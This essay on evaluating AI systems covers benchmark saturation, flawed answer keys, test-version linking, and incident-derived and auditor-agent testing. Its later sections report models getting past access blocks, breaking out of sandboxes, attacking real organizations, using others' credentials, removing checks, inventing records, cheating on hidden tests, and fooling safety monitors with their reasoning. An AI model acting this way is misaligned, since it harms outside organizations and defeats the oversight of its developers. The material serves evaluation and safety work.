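For a single benchmark, the ordinary formula for sampling error is enough. Suppose two models score near 95% on 500 items. The standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 1.38 percentage points

Two models must differ by about 2.7 points (1.96 times the standard error of the difference, 1.38 points) before an evaluator can tell them apart with 95% confidence. A model that scores 95% can gain only five more points, so the benchmark can detect one or two more improvements at most. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 3,650 items.

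This calculation doesn't account for the fact that both models answer the same questions. If one model solves 12 items that the other misses, and misses two that the other solves, it is two points ahead with a margin of error of only about 1.5 points. Comparing results item by item can therefore keep a benchmark useful a little longer.

Errors in the answer key can account for all the points that models still miss on a benchmark. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores much higher has probably seen the wrong answers before. Evaluators should therefore check the key before writing harder questions.

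A saturated benchmark can still detect regressions, even though it can't show which of two excellent models is better. A fall from 95% to 85% after an update would be clear evidence that something had gone wrong.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024 after software engineers checked them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February.

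OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded a particular implementation, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.
- 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them fairly, and the rest were sound, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best model had already reached 80.9%. The audit did not cover the problems that o3 solved reliably, so it can't show how many of those had tests that were too lenient. (Maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches in METR's study.)

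Contamination was harder to repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI could have rewritten the 82 faulty problems, but it couldn't remove the others from models' training data, so retiring the benchmark was reasonable.

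OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, mainly because OpenAI's checks had found less contamination in it. It retracted the recommendation four and a half months later, on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%).

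If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the first count would imply a maximum score of 72.6%. Models had already scored higher, so some broken tasks must have been passable. One reason is that tests can be too lenient, which was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Another is that models can copy solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

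OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results of its audits because it sells models that these benchmarks rank, but Artificial Analysis had its own reason to stop using SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro had many of the same faults as the benchmark it replaced because both took their tasks from the records of real software projects, where programmers write tests to check one particular change. A new benchmark needs the same audit as the old one before anyone recommends it.

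### Correcting FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems with mostly private answers. Its developer, the research organization Epoch AI, corrected it instead of retiring it.

The first repairs were small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two from January 2026. In one case the grader was wrong, so Epoch could re-grade the answers it had saved. In the other the question was wrong, so Epoch had to run the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Keeping old answers makes grader errors very easy to fix, but it doesn't help when the question itself has to change.

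A much larger problem emerged in May, when Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. The table uses the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Tier 4 is the hardest set.

| Set | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
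|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI changed or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%) in a mathematics benchmark. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models kept similar ranks on the revised version but all scored higher. The old version had therefore ranked models fairly well but understated how much mathematics they could do. Anyone who compared a score from the old version with one from the new version would mistake the effect of the corrections for progress.

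FrontierMath could be corrected because most of its problems were private and most of the errors could be fixed without replacing the problem. But the corrections didn't make the test harder. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, missing about five of its 41 private problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which is another reason to be careful when comparing companies' scores.

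### Extending METR's time-horizon suite

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run an agent on the tasks, and fit a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so it describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works.

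To measure an agent, METR needs tasks that the agent fails about half the time. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its suite, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But in its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the new suite as "nearly saturated", and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows what happens at the limit. The model often cheated, for instance by submitting code that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

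| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. Excluding runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure is the usual rule, and it makes sense for someone who wants work done properly, but it can underestimate what a model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly.

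METR has since extended its tests again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

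The longer tasks extend the old scale, but the tasks that depend on judgement may measure a different ability and, if so, need a separate score.

### Keeping CORE-Bench and measuring other things

In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent is given the code and data from a published study and must reproduce the results. When an agent came close to a perfect score, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues kept the benchmark and examined it more closely (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026).

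They read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the tasks and shortcuts in 20. For example, some answers were in saved output files, so an agent could find them without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. The corrected version has 39 tasks, 10 of them new. The best agent still scored 100%, and several others missed only one task.

The researchers then ran five agents five more times each and asked them how confident they were in their answers. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was only 32.1%, and no agent's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The accuracy score doesn't measure how reliable an agent's confidence is, which someone deciding which results to check would want to know. The benchmark also still showed large differences between harnesses, with GPT-5.4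 scoring 94.9% in one and 51.3% in another.

In a small randomized study with 20 papers, people who worked with an agent took less than half as long as people who worked alone. The true difference was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit.

Nadgir and colleagues also wrote 19 tasks in new fields, such as physics and engineering, and found that accuracy was saturated there too. This is weaker evidence, since two agents near 95% would have to differ by more than 10 points for such a small test to separate them. The general approach works well for a benchmark whose tasks still resemble real work, but it can't help if people have moved on to a different kind of work.

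### Refreshing live benchmarks

A live benchmark adds new tasks regularly, so recent ones are unlikely to be in a model's training data. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests, and SWE-rebench collects tasks from GitHub. Both record when each task appeared, which lets an evaluator count only tasks newer than the model.

New tasks don't necessarily reflect new uses. New contest problems still test contest programming, even if most programmers now leave agents to work on whole projects. *LiveAgentBench* comes closer to actual use because it starts from questions that people have recently asked online. Li and colleagues screened these down to 1,112 cases and published 374 tasks, along with a procedure for adding more. The best product they tested solved 35% of the tasks, while people solved 69%.

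Every task still needs one fixed answer, so benchmark designers have to turn requests such as planning a holiday or improving a report into closed questions or leave them out. A benchmark can therefore be updated every month and still miss these kinds of work.

Adding tasks in small batches also makes scores hard to compare. If a benchmark adds 50 tasks a month and a model solves 60% of them, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. If one model scores 60% in March and another scores 66% on different tasks in June, the June tasks may simply have been easier. To check, the evaluator can run the older model on the June tasks, if its developer still offers it.

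### Linking an old version to a new one

Anchor items, which are tasks that stay in both versions of a test, offer another way to compare scores. The simplest method uses a one-parameter response model. It gives each AI model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and the chance of success is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

Ability and difficulty are both measured in units called logits. A model succeeds at a task 50% of the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 73% of the time if its ability is one logit higher. Suppose all tasks in a version are equally difficult. If the new version is one logit harder than the old one, a model that scored 73% on the old version will score 50% on the new one, even though its ability has not changed.

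The evaluator can estimate the difference in difficulty and remove it:

1. Keep some old tasks unchanged as anchors.
2. Run several models on both the anchors and the new tasks.
3. Convert each score to log odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), and subtract. A score of 73% becomes 1 and a score of 50% becomes 0, so the new tasks are one logit harder.
4. Add this difference to the log odds of later models. If a later model scores 62% on the new version, its log odds are 0.5. Adding 1 gives 1.5, which corresponds to 82% on the old version.

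Without the link, a reader would see a drop from 73% to 62%. With it, the reader sees a rise from 73% to 82%.

One model and 50 anchor tasks are not enough to link the versions precisely. If the model scores 73% on the anchors, they alone contribute a standard error of about 0.32 logits. Ten models would reduce this to about 0.1 if their errors were independent. The anchors should also be of medium difficulty, because a task that every model solves gives no information about how the versions differ.

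Leaked anchors produce a more misleading result. If memorized answers raised the first model's anchor score from 73% to 88%, the new tasks would appear two logits harder instead of one. The evaluator would then overestimate every later model.

Linking fails if the new version measures something different from the old one. The difference in difficulty between the anchors and the new tasks should be roughly the same for every model. In this example, a model that scores 50% on the anchors should score about 27% on the new tasks. If it scores 60% on the new tasks instead, while the first model scores 50% on them, the new tasks rank the two models differently than the anchors do, and one conversion can't be right for both. This could easily happen if a developer added overnight agent runs to a chat benchmark. The chat and agent tasks should then have separate scores.

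METR linked its suites more directly by re-estimating the horizons of 14 models with version 1.1. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR also switched testing software at the same time, so the new tasks may not explain all of these changes. A link is easier to interpret if only one thing changes at a time.

METR also relies on human completion time to put old and new tasks on one scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with human time outside that range. An improvement from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A developer who adds 100-hour tasks should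 check how hard they are for AI instead of inferring it from the human time.

### Stable tests or relevant ones

People who track progress over years want a benchmark to stay the same, while people deciding whether to use a system want it to resemble their work. Nadgir and colleagues mostly favor keeping benchmarks stable. They argue that replacing each saturated benchmark with a harder one helps developers who compete on accuracy but gives users little information about how well an agent does a real task.

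Naam makes the case for relevance in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that automatically graded tests favour clear-cut tasks and so overstate how well AI does messy research work. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

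METR already warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Naam's criticism therefore applies more to people who extrapolate the chart to whole jobs than to the measurements themselves. The success rate he prefers as evidence could stay flat while models improve, if employees give harder work to better models. A fixed test avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same.

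But a benchmark with fixed questions may not keep measuring the same thing either. SWE-bench Verified kept the same 500 problems while its top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the problems during training.

The best compromise is usually to keep a fixed, private test set that can show the trend and a separate set, based on current use, that can inform decisions. IIHS likewise kept its older frontal crash test when it added the small-overlap test. Developers should run several models on both sets before they stop using an old version. Keeping both costs more, especially for long tasks, so a small developer may have to give up the trend and keep only the set based on current use, which is more relevant for deciding whether to deploy a system.

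The evaluator should first compare the tasks with current use, then check the answers and graders, and look at headroom last. More than one row of the table may apply.

| What the evaluator finds | What to do | How to handle old scores |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks match current use, but some answers or graders are wrong | Correct the benchmark | Re-grade saved answers, and rerun models where the question changed |
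| The tasks are sound but too easy, and harder ones would test the same ability | Extend it | Link the versions with anchors of medium difficulty |
| Accuracy is saturated, but users still need to know about cost, reliability or the time people save | Keep it and add those measures | Keep the accuracy score as an alarm |
| Answers leak quickly, but the kind of task is still useful | Refresh it regularly | Date every task and rerun some older models on each new batch |
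| Leaks or errors are too widespread to repair | Retire it | Keep the old results public, with the reason for retirement |
| An important deployment mode has no tasks | Build a separate test, and keep the old one for the modes it covers | Don't link or average the two scores |

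## Building a test for a use that has little history

Old conversations can't represent a new deployment mode, so an evaluator needs other material to test it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both described failures in long, mostly unattended runs that their existing tests had not revealed. Their accounts suggest how to build a test when there is little history.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI then allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, it saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

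Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was told to post some results only on the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results to a public site, and the model spent about an hour finding a way past the block on outside access, then submitted them there instead. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so checking one action at a time was not enough.

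OpenAI paused access and built tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had become worse at this during long runs. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed "a small set" of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, and restored limited access.

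According to OpenAI, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. But OpenAI doesn't report how many environments it replayed, what share of bad actions the old and new safeguards caught, or how often the monitor interrupted harmless work. It also reports no outside check. Even a perfect result on a small set would leave a lot of uncertainty, since a monitor that caught all 20 bad actions in a test could still miss about 14% of similar ones.

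Evaluators should also rate the severity of an action by what it would have done if it had worked. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. A similar command may run next time.

### From broken assumptions to scenarios

An evaluator can start building a test before anything has gone wrong by listing the old test's assumptions that the new mode breaks. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Each broken assumption suggests a hazard, and the evaluator can write a scenario in which that hazard could occur. The following table applies this method to the hypothetical expense assistant that works through a backlog overnight.

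| Assumption that no longer holds | Hazard | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reads every reply | An early mistake spreads | The agent misreads a rule that applies to 300 later claims |
| Instructions are recent | The agent loses track of a limit | A ban on paying one supplier, whose invoice appears 400 actions later |
| Every task has a solution | The agent exceeds its permissions to finish | A claim that it can't settle because the receipt is missing |
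| All instructions agree | The agent follows the wrong one | A supplier's form that contradicts company rules |
| One agent works alone | Agents duplicate or spread errors | Two helpers that process the same claim |

Anthropic's experience shows why tests should also combine conditions. In 2026, several Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had previously seen milder forms of the behaviour involved, but it had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within its scope. It is now adding runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents to its tests.

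Eleven conditions that can each be present or absent give 2,048 combinations, but twelve well-chosen scenarios are enough to include every combination of any three conditions. Each scenario still needs repeated runs, and the twelve may miss a failure that requires four conditions at once.

### A small release with stopping rules

Written scenarios cover only what their writers thought of, so the next step is a small, monitored release. This resembles a military operational test, except that the developer usually judges its own system. The developer should decide in advance which single event or what rate of lesser failures will end the release, and who has the authority to stop it. Otherwise, people who want to keep using the system will have to make those decisions after a failure.

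A stopping rule can't take effect until somebody notices the problem. OpenAI (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started on 25 July. AISI detected unauthorized activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, so detection took much longer than the response.

Suppose one run in 500 fails seriously and the developer takes three days to notice the first failure. At 100 runs a day, the developer should expect 0.6 further serious failures before it stops the release. At 10,000 runs a day, it should expect 60. A small release therefore limits the damage from slow detection, but it provides less evidence. After 1,000 runs without a serious failure, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000.

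### Turning incidents into tests

An incident-derived evaluation is a test built from a failure observed in actual use. An exact copy of the incident would be too narrow, so the evaluator needs to find out which conditions mattered. Anthropic did this by restarting models partway through the recorded incidents and changing the evidence available to them.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued attacking when researchers gave it clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. A test that varied only the clues about authorization might therefore have missed Mythos 5's problem.

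The evaluator can then recreate the same conditions in other kinds of technical work, to find behaviour there that a test confined to cybersecurity would miss. Anthropic wrote tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system operations that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

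#### Holding incidents back

Developers will train new models to avoid known failures, so some incidents should be kept out of both the training and the tests that guide it, and saved for a final check. Otherwise a model may pass because it has learned those particular cases. The evaluator should divide incidents by cause, keeping those with the same cause together. For example, four of the runs behind Anthropic's incidents were attacks on the same target in the same exercise. Using three for training and one for the final check would reveal little about how a model behaves in new situations.

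With few incidents, the check is weak. If a company holds back three and the repaired model passes all of them, it could still fail on up to 63% of similar incidents. Evidence from other companies can help. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. Without that model as a control, the production models' result might only have meant that the scenario couldn't provoke an attack from any model.

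Anthropic also built a held-out test of biased reasoning, its term for reading evidence selectively to justify an action. The test has 12 scenarios, and a grader scores each run from 1 (best) to 10. The final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version with more training on appropriate boundaries averaged about 2.8. This is some evidence that the training carried over to new scenarios. However, Anthropic built the test from scenarios that provoked biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other existing models, so any different version might look somewhat better.

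#### Replaying after the fix

A replay can show whether a repair works on the original failure, but a single replay can mislead. Anthropic restarted its incidents just before a harmful action and let other models take the next turn. The table shows roughly how often each model did not proceed.

| Incident | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
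| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Anyone who replayed only the first incident would have thought Opus 5 had no problem left. Each replay also covers only a single turn, after a history that another model wrote, so Anthropic warns against treating the results as estimates of how a model would behave from the start.

OpenAI notes that its replayed runs don't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because of randomness and because it can't rebuild the environment perfectly. A run in which the model never tries anything wrong doesn't test the monitor. It helps to replay each environment several times with each of the four combinations of old or new model and old or new monitor. The evaluator can then see whether the new model attempts fewer bad actions, the new monitor catches more of them, or both.

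Replays can also expose faults in the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But for the internal research model, the monitor reacted only to the reasoning and did not flag the tool calls. Because the same kind of information can help a monitor in one case and hurt it in another, developers should test monitors with and without it.

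### Auditor agents

Waiting for incidents is slow and can be dangerous, so companies also use AI agents to search for failures. OpenAI gives its auditor agents a lot of computing power and lets them change the task and the environment, watch how the model responds and adjust the next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data. When a finding exposes a gap in the existing tests, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a fixed test that it can run on every model.

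The auditors' findings can't show how often a failure happens in actual use, because an auditor deliberately looks for conditions that make the model fail and keeps trying. If a model fails in 1% of attempts, an auditor making 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. Finding one proves that the failure is possible, but the 87% mostly reflects how many attempts the auditor made.

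A failure rate per test run doesn't show how often the failure will happen in use. In Anthropic's recreation of the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says a fixed environment would probably give lower rates, because its auditor actively tried to provoke such actions. Anthropic also doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in use. If they arose in one session in 10,000, an 82% failure rate would mean fewer than one such failure per 10,000 sessions.

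The environment was simulated, and in every run with a severely harmful action, the models had expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake. They might have behaved differently in an environment that gave no signs of being simulated.

A fixed version of the test makes comparisons fairer because the conditions are the same for every model. It still favours models newer than the one in which the auditor found the failure, since a later model may have different weaknesses. Auditors should therefore search each new model for failures afresh as well as running the old tests.

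### A benchmark for agents with memory

Some new uses of AI need a different kind of benchmark, not just harder tasks. A long-lived agent, for example, keeps notes that may go out of date. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReScopeBench, which tests whether agents keep those notes accurate.

The benchmark has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as a cinema booking system. In each application, an agent works through 16 to 32 tasks and can save what it learns. The researchers made 26 changes without telling the agents. For example, a delivery folder might move while the delivery rules stay the same. A good agent would correct the location in its notes and keep the rules. Limited budgets stop agents from rediscovering everything for each task.

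Every model also did the same tasks with its notes cleared each time. The table shows four of the 20 models. The first three columns are average task scores out of 100, and the last is the percentage of required updates the agent had recorded correctly after the first affected task.

| Model | Notes cleared | Notes kept | First task after a change | Updates recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26 | 81 | 50 | 38% |
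| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 78 | 42 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 | 75 | 47 | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 62 | 38 | 29% |

Gemini had the highest update rate. Qwen matched GPT-6 Astra on updates even though its task score was about 15 points lower, so the task score doesn't show how well an agent maintains its notes. An agent can finish a task by searching for the new folder but leave the wrong location in its notes for later tasks.

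The update rates are low partly because the first task after a change may not reveal everything that changed. In a smaller set of cases where agents had recorded the old information correctly, they had replaced 21% of the outdated content after the first affected task and 65% by the fourth. They kept 88% to 91% of the content that was still valid. In each application, each model did only one series of tasks with notes and one without, so small differences between models could be noise. GPT-6 Astra also judged the saved notes, including its own.

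The same design would suit the expense assistant. The evaluator could change one reimbursement limit between nights, then check both the next payments and the agent's notes.

### When the test site is out of date

When evaluators set up the computers that run a test, they also make assumptions about how models behave. Cybersecurity tests often give a model a simulated network to attack, and evaluators assume that the model can't reach anything else. In July 2026, after OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of such an environment, Anthropic reviewed its own tests.

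Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open without the knowledge of Anthropic or Irregular, the outside company that built the environment. That is about one run in 23,500, so someone who read 500 transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the six.

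Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that one fictional target shared its name with a real website, which the company's usual check of new names had missed. Irregular now recommends repeating such checks before every run, because someone may register a matching name after the test is built. This could make the test unsafe even if its files haven't changed.

Irregular also argued that its customers' public reports did not describe materially separate incidents, because the issue came from one scenario. The Record quotes a critic who replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." The critic has a good point, especially since Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its three incidents. Evaluators can use the number of causes to work out how many repairs to make, but to estimate the risk they also need the number of affected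 runs and organizations.

A faulty test site also makes the results harder to interpret. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had also read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly. The false statement about internet access had made it harder to tell whether the models were honestly mistaken or had accepted a mistaken belief because it was convenient.

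A test may need internet access. AISI allowed it in its test so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI identified 19 unauthorized events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt listed the networks that agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the open internet.

Isolation between agents can fail too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate roughly 1,200 agents from one another, but the investigators found that these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their scope did not include OpenAI's planned fixes.

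Communication between agents also undermines the statistics, because most formulas for sampling error assume independent runs. If *n* runs have an average correlation of *c* between their results, they contain roughly as much information about the average as this number of independent runs:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

With a correlation of only 0.01, 1,200 runs give about as much information as 92 independent runs. An evaluator who treated all 1,200 as independent would report an interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

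Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to do the following:

- Verify the isolation before every evaluation, and let the model look for weaknesses under close supervision.
- Confirm that every task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it doesn't.
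- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access.
- Monitor runs as they happen, and end any run that goes beyond its scope.

The wording of the limits matters because a claim about the environment becomes false if someone misconfigures it, whereas an instruction still applies.

### Records of each run

Anthropic's first review missed some runs because it used an AI agent to search for those with possible internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incident of similar severity. The search could have been far smaller if every run had a reliable record of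 its network access.

A commentary in SC Media recommends a dated record for each run with these items:

- the version of the harness or environment
- the network access that was actually in effect
- the list of permitted targets
- the model and its safeguards
- whether other customers shared the environment
- where the tester keeps the logs

It also argues that contracts should require testers to tell customers about a serious fault in any environment used for their runs, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. Customers could then ask which of their past runs were affected.

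The record has to contain measurements as well as intended settings. A record of Anthropic's intended settings would have listed "no internet access" for all six runs. Automatically trying to reach an outside address at the start of each run would have exposed the mistake and taken almost no effort.

### Failures that have not happened yet

Tests derived from incidents cover only failures that somebody has already seen. thezvi criticizes OpenAI's response to its long-running model on these grounds. In his view, fixing one incident after another leaves the underlying problem unsolved, which is that the model puts its task above its instructions. He also notes that OpenAI doesn't explain how its safeguards will catch behaviour that nobody anticipated.

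OpenAI says that improving results on its tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use, which suggests that the tests cover more than the original cases. But this is weak evidence without figures or an outside check. Anthropic acknowledges that its own tests have limits and that other gaps probably remain.

An evaluator can estimate how serious the problem is by sorting incidents into kinds. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents (the Good–Turing estimate). If a company has had 20 incidents, and six kinds have occurred only once, the next incident has about a 30% chance of being a new kind. If every kind has occurred several times, tests based on past incidents cover most of what is likely to happen under the same conditions.

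The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator divides the kinds, and it fails when people start using the system differently. It also doesn't measure severity. Incident-derived tests are useful because old failures return, but evaluators need to combine them with hazard-based scenarios and auditor agents, which can test conditions that users haven't yet created.

### How far monitored release can replace testing

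OpenAI concludes from its long-running model that developers need limited releases because they cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests. The case supports this to some extent, since the company found problems its tests had missed and did so before customers had access.

A limited, monitored release is a poor way to find rare failures. A release of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. If the failure occurs, the harm may already be done. This kind of release therefore works best for failures that are fairly common, easy to notice and possible to undo.

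Letting only staff use a model doesn't necessarily limit the harm either. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model. The next day, it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements can be true, because the attack came from an evaluation rather than ordinary internal use, but the attack still harmed an outside company.

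Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told The Indian Express that outsiders usually check only the final version of a model, although much of the harm can happen earlier. He wants independent assessment during training and better assessment of internal use. One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on learning from the first failure, although it is a judgement about future models that nobody can verify from one incident.

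thezvi accepts that gradual release can work if developers use the early failures to find and fix the underlying problem. Somebody then has to check whether they have done so. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether a developer's planned measures would reliably address the root causes of an incident, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI's account of its long-running model includes no such assessment.

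When failures could be severe, the developer should test in a simulated environment first and then withhold the most dangerous permissions during the limited release. For example, the expense assistant could prepare payments for its first 1,000 overnight runs while a person approves each one. The company would learn how often the agent attempts a wrong payment without losing any money. It would still have to monitor the agent closely after removing the approval step, because running without approval would be another new deployment mode.

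## Setting the conditions under which a result expires

Evaluators can specify which changes in how a company uses an AI system would make their results unreliable. A re-test trigger is an event or date, fixed in advance, after which an evaluation result, even if it is still right, no longer counts until somebody checks or repeats the test.

### What to record with a result

Suppose a company tests a coding assistant in March. The assistant works on one software project, and a programmer approves every command before it runs. The evaluator could record the conditions like this:

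| What to record | Entry for the coding assistant | What would make the results lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting | A new version or setting |
| Harness | Version, system prompt and method of shortening old messages | A change to any of these |
| Tools and permissions | Edits one project and runs commands, with no network access | A new tool or permission |
| Length of run | At most 30 commands | Longer runs |
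| Number of agents | One | Two or more |
| Supervision | A programmer approves every command | Any command that runs without approval |
| Date of test | 2–6 March | 6 September, even if nothing else has changed |
| Uses not covered | Unattended work, customer data, releasing software | Any of these uses |

Without the last row, a reader can't tell whether the assistant passed a test of unattended work or was never given one. Ariane 5's engineers had no similar entry for the highest velocity their software could handle.

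NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration as extra issues in tests of agents. An evaluator should therefore also report how many times the agent attempted each task and how much the results varied.

### The EU's Code of Practice

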